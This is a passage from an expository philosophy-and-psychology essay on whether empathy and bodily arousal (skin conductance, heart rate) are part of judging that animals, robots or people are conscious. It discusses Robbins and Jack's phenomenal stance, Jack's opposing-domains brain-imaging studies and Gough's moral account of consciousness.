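# Empathy and bodily emotional response in judging whether other beings are conscious

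## What it means to attribute consciousness, and what empathy and arousal are

People often have feelings and bodily reactions when they judge that an animal, a machine or another person is conscious. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what these reactions contribute to the judgement. Some hold that nobody can fully regard a being as conscious without them, while others would exclude emotion from the judgement altogether. The disagreement matters most when the being cannot describe its own experience.

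Suppose a man steps on his dog's paw and the dog yelps. A friend across the room flinches. Her muscles tighten, her palms sweat a little and her heart rate changes. She feels something unpleasant, and may picture a boot coming down on her own foot. She judges that the dog is in pain, and she wants it to be all right. These responses happen within a second or two and feel like a single event, but they can occur separately. A slammed door would also make her flinch, without any thought of another's pain. A vet used to hearing dogs yelp may judge that the dog is in pain and feel very little.

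### Consciousness and other minds

Judging that a dog is in pain, in the ordinary sense, means judging that it has experiences. Philosophers call this *phenomenal consciousness*. In Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be the creature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* distinguishes this sense from being awake and from perceiving and responding to one's surroundings. Few people would deny that a dog or a fish is conscious in these other senses. Ned Block added *access consciousness*, in which a mental representation is available for reasoning and for rationally controlling action. Access and experience are different ideas, but one may still be evidence for the other, as fever is evidence of influenza even though a patient can have either alone.

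To attribute consciousness to another being is to judge that it has experiences, or to treat it as though it does. People can do one without the other. For example, a child who tucks in a doll may say, if asked, that dolls feel nothing. The experiences need not be emotional. Someone who credits a fish with seeing blue has attributed consciousness to it, but no emotion. Wyrwa (2025), in *The bad and the good about the phenomenal stance*, criticizes some theorists for conflating experience with emotion.

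Nobody can directly observe a dog's pain. This raises the *problem of other minds*, which is how anyone can know, or justify believing, that other beings think and feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes a "thin" doubt about what someone is feeling on a given occasion, which people deal with daily, from a "thick" doubt about whether anyone else has a mind at all. It also describes a conceptual problem, which is how a person can even have the idea of a mind other than her own.

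John Stuart Mill answered the thick doubt with an argument from analogy. Other people have bodies like his and show the outward signs that feelings cause in him, so he concludes that they have feelings too. Critics replied that he was generalising from a single instance and that nobody could check the conclusion. Many philosophers now prefer an inference to the best explanation, on which the hypothesis that other people have minds explains their behaviour better than any rival, such as that God works them like puppets. This reasoning suits animals better than Mill's does, because it does not require them to behave or feel as humans do. Andrew Melnyk objected that behaviour by itself is too little evidence, and that the inference still relies on what each person knows from her own case. A. J. Ayer argued that even telepathy would not let one person have another's experience, since any experience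 she came to share would be her own. In the same way, the friend's discomfort at the yelp is her own, and whether it is any guide to the dog's state is a separate question.

Doubt about whether fishes, octopuses and bees are conscious is a practical problem, because these animals cannot report anything. Doubt about other humans is a philosophical exercise that nobody bases policy on. Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, calls the task of determining which systems are phenomenally conscious the *distribution problem*. This differs from finding out what a bee's experience is like, if it has any. Researchers approach the problem through markers, fallible signs that raise the probability of consciousness, much as people identified gold by its shine before anyone knew its atomic structure. They disagree about which markers to use. Some look for working memory and attention,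 while supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, doubt that any functional sign is relevant.

Behaviour that moves onlookers may be a poor marker of consciousness. In 1874 T. H. Huxley reported that a frog with a severed spinal cord, or with large parts of its brain missing, still showed reflexes very similar to those of an intact frog. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that much of what people call a fear response, in humans and other mammals, comes from a defensive circuit separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. If he is right, an animal's writhing can distress an onlooker without showing whether the animal feels anything.

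### Contagion, empathy and concern

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Researchers have since broadened its meaning considerably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* notes that one definition from 1969 covered every emotional reaction to another's perceived emotion, which includes envy and delight at a rival's misfortune. *Affective reaction* is a better name for so wide a class, since the reaction need not resemble anything the other being feels. Narrower terms describe particular ways of responding.

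*Emotional contagion* is catching another's emotion without representing it as the other's. Panic spreads through a crowd this way, and each person feels it as her own. A newborn that cries when it hears another newborn cry is probably a pure case. It cannot yet fully distinguish itself from the other, so it can hardly be feeling anything on the other's behalf, imagining the other's position or wishing the other well.

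In *affective empathy*, a person feels something because she takes another to feel it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* quotes David Hume, who called this "sympathy" in the eighteenth century and required that the feeling be "conceiv'd to belong to another person". Theorists disagree about how closely the two feelings must match. Some require them to be very similar, while the psychologist Martin Hoffman requires only that the observer's feeling fit the other's situation better than it fits her own. By his definition, sadness at seeing a child play happily, unaware of a grave diagnosis, still counts. Affective empathy can occur without imagination or concern. A passenger who sees a stranger weeping on a train may become sad and know that the stranger's sadness is the cause, yet have no idea what has happened to the stranger and feel no urge to help.

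*Imaginative empathy* means representing another's experience by imagining being in their position. A poker player does this coldly when he imagines how a large bet would feel to his opponent, to exploit the answer. It differs from plain inference, as when someone learns that an acquaintance has depression and concludes that he is sad, without imagining or sharing his experience. Psychologists sometimes call this kind of inference "cognitive empathy".

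*Concern*, which many authors now call sympathy, is feeling for someone and wanting their trouble to end. Recognizing in a detached way that someone needs help may be enough to produce it. A donor who reads of a flood and sends money has shown concern, perhaps without feeling any of the victims' fear or imagining herself in their place.

In personal distress, an observer feels bad because someone else is suffering, but does not feel bad for the sufferer. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite cross the road to avoid a man beaten by robbers. On one reading, the sight overwhelmed them, and they moved away to relieve their own distress. The friend who flinches at the yelp might leave the room for the same reason.

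In everyday life, these responses occur together. A mourner at the funeral of a friend's child may catch the sadness around her, imagine the parents' grief, feel for them, and resent losing a working day. Researchers also use the terms differently. Preston and de Waal (2001), in *Empathy*, use "empathy" for the whole family of responses, including contagion and helping. They also list personal distress as a synonym for contagion, though most philosophers would distinguish the two. Two studies that both report "more empathy" may therefore have measured different things.

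Brain imaging gives some support to a division between sharing a state and attributing one. In *Neural sources of empathy*, Zaki and Ochsner (2013) reviewed evidence that regions such as the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex respond both when a person is in pain and when she watches someone else in pain. Reasoning about what others believe or intend engages an almost entirely separate network, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. They warned against reading too much into this separation, because experimenters had used bare pictures of faces to study sharing and written stories to study attribution, so each task invited only one of the two processes.

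### Arousal and how researchers measure it

The friend's sweating and altered heartbeat are *autonomic arousal*, involuntary activation that the autonomic nervous system produces. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* describes the system's two main divisions: the sympathetic, which prepares the body to meet a threat, and the parasympathetic, which conserves energy. Both are always active, and a single emotion often changes the activity of both.

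Skin conductance is one of the most common measures. Sympathetic nerves drive the sweat glands of the palms and soles, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* describes how the experimenter passes a small current between two electrodes, usually on two fingers, and records the changes. The resulting trace has a slowly drifting level with brief peaks, called *skin conductance responses*. According to *Short-Term Detection of Dynamic Stress Levels in Exergaming with Wearables*, a response typically comes one to five seconds after the event that set it off, and any peak above 0.05 microsiemens (millionths of the standard unit of conductance) counts. Winkler and Appel (2024) give a threshold of 0.1 microsiemens in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, so laboratories can count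 different numbers of responses in the same trace. About one person in ten shows no variation in skin conductance.

Heart rate is harder to interpret because both divisions of the autonomic nervous system act on the heart, but the direction of change can be informative. People's hearts tend to slow when they feel concern for someone in distress, whereas a macaque's heart speeds up when a dominant animal approaches.

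The third common measure, which is not autonomic, is electrical activity in the corrugator, the muscle that draws the brows into a frown. Electrodes above the eyebrow record it. *Establishing the validity and robustness of facial electromyography measures* reports that this activity rises in response to negative pictures and words. The muscle that pulls the mouth into a smile responds to positive ones.

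*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* describes a common scheme in which heart rate and facial muscle activity indicate valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and skin conductance indicates intensity. The scheme is only approximate. In the experiment reported in *Multilevel analysis of facial expressions of emotion and script*, heart rate was higher for angry, fearful, surprised and happy faces than for sad, disgusted or neutral ones, so it did not separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones.

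An old hypothesis holds that fear, anger and sadness each have their own autonomic "fingerprint", which would let such a recording identify a particular emotion. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, tested this in a meta-analysis and could not confirm it. Quigley and Barrett (2014), in *Is there consistency and specificity of autonomic changes during emotional episodes?*, had already found minimal evidence that autonomic responses are consistent or specific across studies. *How Do Amusement, Anger and Fear Influence Heart Rate* defends the hypothesis and attributes the mixed record to poor methods, such as failing to check that participants felt the intended emotion. But the signals may also arise without emotion. Skin conductance also rises with novelty, anticipation and a deep breath, and someone whose face looks angry may be concentrating.

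Even if the defenders of fingerprints are right, a bodily recording would not show what an observer believes. If it proved that the friend was afraid, it still could not show whether she thought the dog was in pain, feared that it would bite, or disliked sudden noises. The vet could be completely certain that the dog is suffering and still have a flat trace. To find out what people believe, researchers have to ask them or watch what they do.

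### From another's state to one's own body

Preston and de Waal, a psychologist and a primatologist, proposed the *perception-action model* to explain how perceiving another's state can produce a bodily response, as when a dog's yelp makes a person's palms sweat. In this model, the observer must first attend to the other's state, and she attends more when the two depend on each other, as relatives or partners in a task do. Perceiving the state then activates her own representations of that state, of the situation and of the individual in it. These representations are patterns of neural activity that fire reliably in response to a given stimulus and that experience has helped to shape. If the other has bruised a foot, they include whatever her brain has retained from her own bruised feet. The representations then prime or produce the bodily responses that go with them, such as a faster pulse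 or a wince.

The sequence runs automatically, without conscious effort. It may not produce visible action, because the prefrontal cortex or the spinal cord can inhibit the movement. Adults inhibit their responses more than infants do, although hidden responses, including hormonal ones, may continue after the outward signs have gone. The response may match the other's state, as when someone becomes distressed at another's distress, or address it, as when someone offers comfort.

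Preston and de Waal drew much of their evidence from animals. In a 1959 experiment, rats reacted when another rat was shocked, even if they had never been shocked themselves. The reaction was stronger in rats that had been shocked before, and strongest in those that had been shocked at the same time as the other rat. Conditioning could also explain that last result, since those rats may simply have learned to expect pain when another rat squealed. It cannot explain the reaction of the rats that had never been shocked, though their response faded quickly. In a 1964 study, rhesus monkeys could pull either of two chains for food, and the chain that gave more food also shocked another monkey in plain view. Two-thirds of them came to prefer the other chain, which gave half as much food. One monkey stopped pulling either chain for five days, and another for twelve.

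The model works best for pain, fear and other states that show in the body, and less well for states that depend on context. Zaki and Ochsner point out that the same shove may start a fight or save someone from an oncoming bus, and that a weeping athlete may just have won an Olympic gold medal. An observer who merely resonated with the tears would misread what the athlete felt. The sequence also includes no step in which the observer judges that the other is conscious. "Perception" in the model includes imagination and association, so something that only looked hurt could presumably set off the whole process.

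### Cause, justification and constitution

The friend flinched and judged that the dog was in pain. Her reaction might be related to her judgement in three ways, and much of the dispute depends on which one a writer has in mind.

The causal question is whether affective reactions lead people to attribute consciousness. Psychologists could investigate this by strengthening or dulling the reaction and seeing whether the attribution changes. The justificatory question is whether a reaction is a good reason to think the attribution is correct. That depends on whether such reactions occur when the other being is feeling something and are absent when it is not. For philosophers who hold that people simulate or directly perceive the feelings of others, it depends on whether empathy is itself a way of knowing. The constitutive question is what attributing consciousness consists of. According to Philip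 Robbins and Anthony Jack, whose position Gough summarises, regarding something as a subject of experience requires a felt appreciation of its states, and involuntary arousal is a core part of that appreciation.

A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. A man who fears heights may believe that a sound bridge is about to fall, but his fear would cause the belief without justifying it. A pang at the sight of a struggling creature could likewise produce a belief that it is in pain. Justification can also occur without causation. If a researcher had somehow established that her skin conductance rises when, and only when, dogs are in pain, a colleague who read her trace would have evidence about whether a dog was in pain, and could form his belief without feeling anything.

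Whether a felt response partly constitutes regarding a being as conscious is a separate question from whether it is evidence that the being is conscious. Similarly, exchanging vows is part of a wedding but is no evidence that the couple are well suited. If a felt response were part of regarding a being as conscious, the vet who calmly reports that the dog is in pain would not be fully regarding it as a subject, however accurate her report. The friend who flinched would meet the standard but might still be mistaken about the dog. An account of what it is to regard a being as conscious also leaves open what it is for the being to be conscious. Gough wants to connect the two, but he grants that the first lends only weak support to his view of the second.

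## The view that regarding something as conscious requires an emotional response

The philosopher Philip Robbins and the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack proposed this view in 2006. On their account, the calm vet has classified the dog's state correctly but does not regard the dog as having feelings in the way people ordinarily regard one another. Robbins and Jack presented the view as an addition to Daniel Dennett's theory of how people make sense of complicated things.

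### Dennett's stances and what they leave out

Dennett, a philosopher of mind, held that people predict what a thing will do by taking one of three *stances* toward it. Theriault and Young (2014) give everyday examples in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*. Someone who sees one billiard ball roll toward another takes the *physical stance* when she uses what she knows about matter and force to predict that the second ball will move. If she sets an alarm clock for seven and expects it to ring then, she is taking the *design stance*, because she relies on what the clock is for. She has no reason to think about its mechanism until it breaks.

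Neither approach is much use to a novice playing a chess computer, because she cannot calculate what the circuits will do and does not know how the program chooses its moves. She does better to assume that the computer wants to win and will play accordingly, whether or not it really thinks. This is the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

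The intentional stance can also mislead. Theriault and Young retell Nate Silver's account of Garry Kasparov's 1997 contest with IBM's Deep Blue. In an earlier contest Kasparov had taken the design stance. He knew that the machine drew its openings from an archive of past games, so he played openings that were rare in it. In the first game of 1997, a bug made the program pick a move at random after it failed to settle on one. The result was a suicidal rook move that nothing Kasparov knew of the machine's design could explain. He was shaken, apparently began to look for a purpose behind its play, and later accused IBM of letting a grandmaster choose its moves.

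The intentional stance does not bring moral concern with it. A player who credits her chess computer with plans could take it apart a minute later without a qualm. People can also give up the stance toward someone and still care about his pain. Dennett remarked that when people declare a man insane, they stop holding him accountable but still treat him as a person in most dealings. He did not pursue the point, but Robbins and Jack did, proposing that people also take a *phenomenal stance*, in which they regard a thing as a subject of experience. Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff's *The genuine problem of consciousness* describes the intentional stance as helping people to compete and cooperate, and the phenomenal stance as having a special role in social bonding and moral thinking.

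### What the phenomenal stance involves

Robbins and Jack, quoted by Gough, describe the stance as treating something as a "locus" of experience. Someone who takes it toward a dog attributes particular experiences to the dog, such as pain in its paw, but the stance "involves more than mere rote ascription". It also requires "a felt appreciation of their qualitative character", that is, of what those experiences are like. A medical student who has memorised that kidney stones cause severe pain can attribute that pain to a patient by rote, while one who has had a kidney stone and winces as the patient describes the pain has something closer to felt appreciation.

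*Instinctive empathy*, an involuntary and emotionally charged response to the other being, drives this appreciation. Robbins and Jack call this empathy "hot" and count the autonomic arousal that comes with it as a core part of the stance. On their view, the wincing student's quickened pulse is part of her regarding the patient as in pain.

Arousal alone would not be enough, because a slammed door also produces it. The response must suit what Robbins and Jack call the "hedonic value" of the experience, meaning how good or bad it is for the one who has it. People usually, but not always, find it pleasant to watch someone's pleasure and distressing to watch someone's distress. A torturer who enjoys his victim's screams is highly aroused, and his enjoyment seems to depend on a vivid sense that the victim is suffering. If the stance always required a fitting reaction, he would not fully regard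 his victim as conscious, which is hard to believe when his aim is to make the victim suffer. Robbins and Jack could answer that he is sensitive to how bad the pain is for the victim but that his reaction has gone wrong. That answer would loosen the link between the stance and moral concern.

### The argument for an essential role for feeling

Their argument starts from psychology and ends with a claim about what it is to regard something as conscious. In outline it runs:

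1. People can treat a thing as having beliefs and desires without regarding it as a subject of experience, and they can do the reverse.
2. Different mechanisms support these two capacities, and the capacities serve different purposes, so they amount to different stances.
3. Regarding something as a subject of experience includes grasping that its states are good or bad for it.
4. Grasping this involves being moved by it.
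5. So nobody can fully regard a thing as a subject of experience without responding to it emotionally.

There is good evidence that the capacities are separable. Theriault and Young cite surveys in which people credited a robot with complex goals but with little capacity for pain or fear. People readily credit a baby with the ability to feel, but not with much ability to plan. Evidence from brain damage also supports the distinction. Robbins and Jack link the intentional stance to cognitive empathy, which is understanding another's state, and the phenomenal stance to emotional empathy, which is sharing it. Damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, toward the side of the frontal lobe, impairs emotional empathy in particular, while damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the brain's midline, impairs cognitive empathy. Robbins and Jack also appealed to a contrast between psychopathy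 and autism, which Theriault and Young consider less clear-cut than it first appeared.

The separation is probably not complete. In an experiment by Adam Waytz and colleagues, which Theriault and Young describe, participants watched videos of robots doing chores. Some earned a bonus for predicting what a robot would do next, such as whether it would put the clean dishes in a drawer or on the counter. These participants rated the robots as having more of a mind than participants who only watched did. The ratings covered emotions and consciousness as well as intentions and desires. The intentional stance is a way of predicting behavior, and wanting to predict the robots may have led people to attribute experience to them as well. However, the reported difference is for all the ratings combined, so the items on intentions could account for most of it.

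Even a complete separation would not show that feeling is essential. People might have a distinct capacity for attributing experience that works without emotion, just as they have a distinct capacity for recognizing faces. The argument therefore depends on the claims about good and bad states, for which Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff offer some support. They expect science to explain what distinguishes one kind of pain from another, but they doubt that any account of mechanisms could express the badness of pain. In their view, people know that badness immediately from their own case. People need this knowledge to plan well, and they would lose their friends if they did not also see their friends' pain as bad.

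This is a good argument that a person who fails to see pain as bad has missed something central about it, but it does not show that she must feel anything to see that pain is bad. The vet gives the dog a painkiller, chooses the gentlest way to set the paw, and tells the owner to be more careful. She is treating the pain as bad for the dog, even though her skin conductance may not change.

### Sadness, bats and a patient who saw only shapes

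Robbins and Jack also argue from sadness. They write that a person with no understanding of sadness cannot regard anyone else as sad in the "full-blooded" way that their stance requires. The claim is plausible, but understanding sadness might depend either on having been sad at some time or on feeling a little sad now. The vet has been sad and in pain before, so she meets the requirement if it concerns her past. The argument would show that she fails to regard the dog fully as a subject only if the requirement concerns what she feels now.

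Even if people must have felt sadness to understand it in others, they may not need to have felt it to regard others as conscious. Thomas Nagel argued that humans cannot know what it is like for a bat to be a bat. His readers can accept this only if they already regard the bat as having experiences, including some that they cannot understand. Similarly, a woman who had never been sad could believe that her weeping friend was in some unpleasant state unlike any she had felt, and could want it to end. She would regard her friend as conscious, and might care a good deal about her, without knowing what the state was like. The argument from sadness therefore bears on which experiences people can attribute with understanding, but does not settle whether they can attribute experience at all without emotion.

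Clinical evidence gives this view some support but does not settle the matter. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short film of moving geometric shapes. Most viewers see a bullying large triangle chase a brave small one, which rescues a circle, before the large triangle smashes up a room in frustration. Theriault and Young report how a patient known as SM, who has damage to the amygdala on both sides of her brain, described the film. She used far fewer emotional and social words than healthy viewers did, and far more words about movement. Her case suggests that brain structures involved in emotion help people to see minds in moving things. But her descriptions lacked social as well as emotional content, so the damage did not impair the phenomenal stance alone. Triangles also have no feelings, and someone who does not spontaneously call one furious may still be able to regard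 a crying person as sad.

### The opposing-domains hypothesis

Robbins and Jack suspected from the start that their stance competes with thinking about mechanisms. Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff observe that people readily mix the intentional and physical stances, as when they say that a computer "is trying to print". It is much harder to regard something as a feeling being and a physical mechanism at once. Robbins and Jack called the underlying condition "cognitive Balkanization", meaning more or less hard-wired limits on the flow of information between competing brain networks.

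Jack and his collaborators later developed this into the *opposing-domains hypothesis*, which concerns two large brain networks. The *default mode network* includes areas along the midline and at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, and it becomes less active during most demanding laboratory tasks. The *task-positive network*, in the upper parietal and outer frontal areas, becomes more active during the same tasks. Friedman and Jack, in *Mapping cognitive structure onto the landscape of philosophical debate*, compare the two networks to the ends of a see-saw. In their scheme, the phenomenal stance raises activity in the default mode network above its resting level and lowers activity in the task-positive network below its own. The physical stance does the opposite. The intentional stance uses both networks, because it involves working out what to do with information about other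 minds while remaining emotionally detached.

Before Jack's group ran its main experiment, researchers had found many tasks that suppressed the default mode network, but hardly any that activated it while suppressing the opposing network. Jack, Dawson and colleagues (2012), in *fMRI reveals reciprocal inhibition between social and physical cognitive domains*, looked for tasks that would fully produce each pattern. They scanned 45 students with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. The students solved social and mechanical problems, both as text and as video. One social text told of a girl who takes sweets from a jar, feels guilty and puts them back, and asked whether her mother knows. One mechanical text told of a snowmobile driver who fires a flare straight up and then brakes, and asked whether the flare will land in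 front of him, which it will. Students had 20 seconds to read or watch and 7 seconds to answer yes or no. They rested for more than a quarter of the scanning time, which gave the researchers a baseline for measuring both rises and falls in activity.

In this group, 54% of the cortical surface responded differently to social and mechanical problems, whether the problems were presented as text or video. A more cautious analysis, designed to generalize to the wider population, gave 21%. A difference between tasks doesn't show that either task suppresses activity, so the researchers also compared each task with rest. Activity in some areas rose above the resting level during both social tasks and fell below it during both mechanical tasks, while other areas showed the reverse pattern.

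They then used scans of 396 other people lying at rest to map the areas whose activity tended to fall as activity in the mechanical areas rose. The map matched the areas that social problems had activated and mechanical problems had suppressed, with a spatial correlation of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation for the opposite pattern was 0.91. The antagonism therefore seems to be part of how the brain is organized, since it also appears when people are not doing a task.

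The mechanical problems were harder for the students, who answered 71.7% of the video questions and 65.7% of the text questions correctly, compared with 85.3% and 80.4% for the social problems. Jack and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the result by comparing the easier mechanical problems with the harder social ones, and the difference between the networks remained. They had also made the social texts about eleven words longer on average, so heavier demands on visual attention could not explain why the mechanical texts produced more activity in areas associated with attention. A common rival theory holds that the default mode network handles attention to oneself and the other network handles attention to the outside world. This theory fits these results badly, because every task required students to attend to a text or video about people and things they did not know.

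The review *Antagonistic neural networks underlying differentiated leadership roles*, which sets out the hypothesis, describes the opposition between the networks as generally accepted but its interpretation as less widely accepted. The experiment is of limited help in assessing the interpretation relevant here. Its social problems combined beliefs, emotions and moral conflict, and Jack and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which of these suppressed the task-positive network. The question about the girl's mother is about what someone knows, a standard subject for the intentional stance. No task involved judging whether something was conscious, and all the characters were obviously people.

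The location of the activity also fits poorly with a theory about "hot" empathy. Zaki and Ochsner distinguished a network for sharing another's state from a network for attributing it, and the areas that the social problems activated are mostly in the second. Jack and colleagues themselves link the default mode network to the more cognitive side of emotion, in which people represent feelings to themselves. Their results are at least as consistent with a stance in which people think about feelings as with one in which they share them.

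Other findings make the two domains harder to separate. Yamakawa, Kanai and colleagues (2009), in *Social Distance Evaluation in Human Parietal Cortex*, found that judging how compatible people are and judging how far away objects are engaged a common area of the parietal cortex. Friedman and Jack can accommodate this, since rating people for compatibility is detached and so would count as taking the intentional stance. But if social tasks are classed as detached because they activate the task-positive network, no result could count as evidence against the hypothesis. It needs an independent measure of emotional engagement, such as skin conductance.

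### René and the mystery of consciousness

Robbins and Jack think the tension between the stances explains why consciousness seems impossible to explain in physical terms. David Chalmers called this the *hard problem*. Even a full account of how the brain processes information seems not to explain why any of that processing comes with experience. Leibniz had made a similar point in 1714. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a person could walk around inside it, as in a mill, and said the visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception.

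Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff answer with a thought experiment that Jack devised with Tim Shallice. René, named after Descartes, is a sophisticated robot who lives among similar robots and forms his own concepts as he learns. To make learning easier, his designers have given him two separate systems. One handles physical objects and mechanical reasoning, while the other handles dealings with other robots and also represents René's own internal states, because knowledge of himself is a rough guide to them and vice versa. Each system develops a rich set of concepts over time, but the two process different information for different purposes, and nothing connects their concepts. René can recognize many of his own internal states, yet he cannot describe any of them in mechanical terms. Minds and objects seem to him to be fundamentally different kinds of thing, and he is inclined to become a dualist.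 If someone persuades him that his internal states are physical, he will accept this without understanding how it could be true.

On this view, the gap between mind and matter lies in how people think about the two. Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff compare it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They also compare the search for a biological basis of consciousness to a search for the biological basis of beauty. Friedman and Jack add that nobody finds it mysterious that water is H2O, because both concepts belong to physical thinking, whereas saying that a pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres requires translating between systems of thought that resist translation. They call themselves physicalists who take a dualism of concepts seriously.

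René's story explains well how a purely physical creature could come to find dualism compelling, but it does not refute dualism. A dualist could accept all of it and add that in humans the two systems track two kinds of thing. Jack, Robbins and Roepstorff can reply only that their explanation assumes less. The imaging results also do not show that the two kinds of concept can never be brought together. Suppression makes it hard to use both networks at once, but people can switch between them. In the 2012 experiment, the suppression also weakened when students answered the questions, and both networks were active then.

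Emotion also plays no role in the story. René's social system predicts other robots, manages how they see him and monitors his own states, and it could do all this without his feeling anything for them. Two unconnected sets of concepts are enough to make him a dualist. If the same separation makes consciousness puzzling to humans, the puzzle is not evidence that regarding something as conscious requires instinctive empathy. The case for empathy still depends on the claim that people must respond emotionally to grasp the badness of pain.

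### Whether the thesis is true by definition

Robbins and Jack allow that a person can attribute sadness without feeling anything, but they hold that she cannot do so in the "full-blooded" way. If "full-blooded" just means "with feeling", though, the thesis is only that nobody can attribute sadness with feeling unless she feels something. No experiment could count against that, and the vet would have no reason to mind failing the test.

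Their best reply is that the phenomenal stance is a real psychological state with features beyond those in its definition. If they are right, someone who takes it should temporarily find mechanical thinking harder, be less willing to use the other being as a tool, and find consciousness more puzzling. Someone who attributes consciousness without emotion should show none of these effects, or much weaker ones. These predictions could turn out to be false, and some evidence already bears on them. Jack and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had just worked on mathematical problems gave less to charity after seeing the picture and story of someone in distress. Robbins and Jack's 2012 experiments on moral concern and the attribution of experience test another part of the idea.

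The distinction between believing and appreciating need not be merely verbal, as a comparison with moral judgement shows. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps the slave Jim to escape while believing that it is wrong to do so. Many readers think Huck deserves credit. The chapter argues that he appreciates a moral reason through the way it feels to him, without believing that it is a moral reason. This appreciation makes a difference because it leads him to act against his stated belief. Someone might likewise believe that fish feel pain but handle them as though they did not, until the sight of one thrashing on the deck moves her to appreciate its pain.

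This reply saves the thesis by narrowing it to a claim about one important way of regarding a being as conscious, and the vet's judgement still counts as attributing consciousness. It also makes felt appreciation depend on what a person does next, so the vet, who is careful with the dog, may show more of it than the friend who flinches and leaves the room. Gough, who is sympathetic to Robbins and Jack, doubts that they use "phenomenal consciousness" in the same sense as other philosophers. Wyrwa points to the same weakness in objecting that such theories confuse experience with emotion. Seeing blue, for example, is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so instinctive empathy has very little to respond to.

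### Whether imaginative empathy can be involuntary

Robbins and Jack describe the arousal in instinctive empathy as involuntary. Gough interprets instinctive empathy as a morally engaged form of imaginative empathy, in which a person reconstructs and occupies another's perspective. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. Imagining another's perspective often takes time and effort, and a person can decline to do it, whereas arousal such as sweating palms begins within seconds and is involuntary. Each can also occur without the other. A newborn cries when it hears crying, without imagining another's perspective, and a poker player can imagine an opponent's nerves while staying calm.

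The simplest way to reconcile them is to say that imagination can be involuntary. The friend who heard the yelp pictured a boot coming down on her foot without deciding to. The automatic sequence in Preston and de Waal's perception-action model might work this way, with a quick, involuntary act of imagination producing the arousal. But the representations in that model may only be traces of the observer's past injuries, and activating them is far from reconstructing what the injury is like for a dog.

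Jack's later work suggests another answer. Jack and colleagues deny that the default mode network is wholly automatic, because doing a demanding task while thinking about other minds interferes with that thinking and reduces the network's activity. If the phenomenal stance depends on that network, taking the stance uses limited mental resources, and people can be too occupied with other tasks to take it. People may therefore have some choice about whether to take the stance, but the emotion that follows is involuntary.

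This position is coherent, but it reverses the order of events that made the theory attractive. Theriault and Young define emotional empathy as having the form "I feel X because you feel X", so the observer must already take the other to be feeling something. The emotion therefore cannot be what first leads the observer to regard the dog as a subject. Robbins and Jack could accept that a minimal, unemotional attribution comes first and that feeling turns it into a full one. In that case, the friend's flinch belongs to the phenomenal stance only if she had already, in that first second, taken the dog to be hurt, and otherwise it was a reaction to a noise.

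## The view that being conscious partly consists in being a fit object of empathy

Robbins and Jack's theory describes what the friend does when she regards the dog as hurt, but not what must be true of the dog. The philosopher Joseph Gough draws on their theory to propose an account of that, in a paper published online in 2024 and in print in 2025. On his view, which he calls the *moral option*, moral facts help determine which beings are conscious. A dog is conscious partly because it matters morally, whereas most philosophers who link consciousness to mattering morally suppose that a dog matters because it can feel.

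### What the moral option claims

In its basic form, the view is that some moral property partly determines phenomenal consciousness. Gough, with some caution, calls this property moral status. It follows that nothing can be conscious without moral status. The view still allows beings that aren't conscious to have moral status, and Gough believes that people in comas, for example, have it.

His preferred version adds that a conscious system is an appropriate object of morally engaged imaginative empathy, partly because it has moral status. This kind of empathy means imagining being in the system's position in a way that stirs moral motivation and emotion. A conscious state is one that a person ought to imagine when she empathizes with the system. For example, someone empathizing with the dog should imagine the soreness of its paw but can leave out its blood sugar.

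The view concerns whether empathy would be appropriate, so nobody's actual reaction settles whether a being is conscious. The dog's status is the same whether the vet stays calm or the friend flinches. A doll would not become conscious by making everyone weep, and a fish might be conscious even if it moved nobody. Gough also allows that some conscious beings may be too strange for any human to empathize with. Evidence that people feel more for puppies than for eels therefore does not count against his view.

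Gough derived the idea from Robbins and Jack's work by following a step in Dennett's argument. Dennett thought that people treat a chess computer as wanting to win because doing so is useful, but also that something about the computer must explain why this is useful. The computer's behaviour has a real pattern, which can be described more briefly in terms of beliefs and desires than by any list of its moves. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to be a system that warrants being treated this way, which he calls taking the intentional stance. Gough suggests that, similarly, a system must warrant instinctive empathy to be conscious.

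He admits that this supports his view only weakly. He is unsure what Robbins and Jack mean by consciousness, whether Dennett's step works for beliefs, and whether it would carry over to experience if it did. There is good reason for the last doubt, because the intentional stance can be tested by whether its predictions succeed, and empathy has no obvious equivalent test. A player who attributes the wrong goals to her chess computer will predict its moves badly and lose, but a child who empathizes with a doll may never run into trouble.

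### Grounding and anchoring

Moral facts might determine consciousness in two ways, as grounds or as anchors, a distinction Gough takes from the philosopher Brian Epstein. A *ground* is a fact about a particular thing that makes it a member of a category. An *anchor* is a fact that fixes what the category requires. If an object is a teapot entirely because of its shape, size and resistance to heat, those facts are its grounds. The anchors are facts about how people make and drink tea, which explain why a teapot needs those features. A shopkeeper can tell that something is a teapot without thinking about the anchors.

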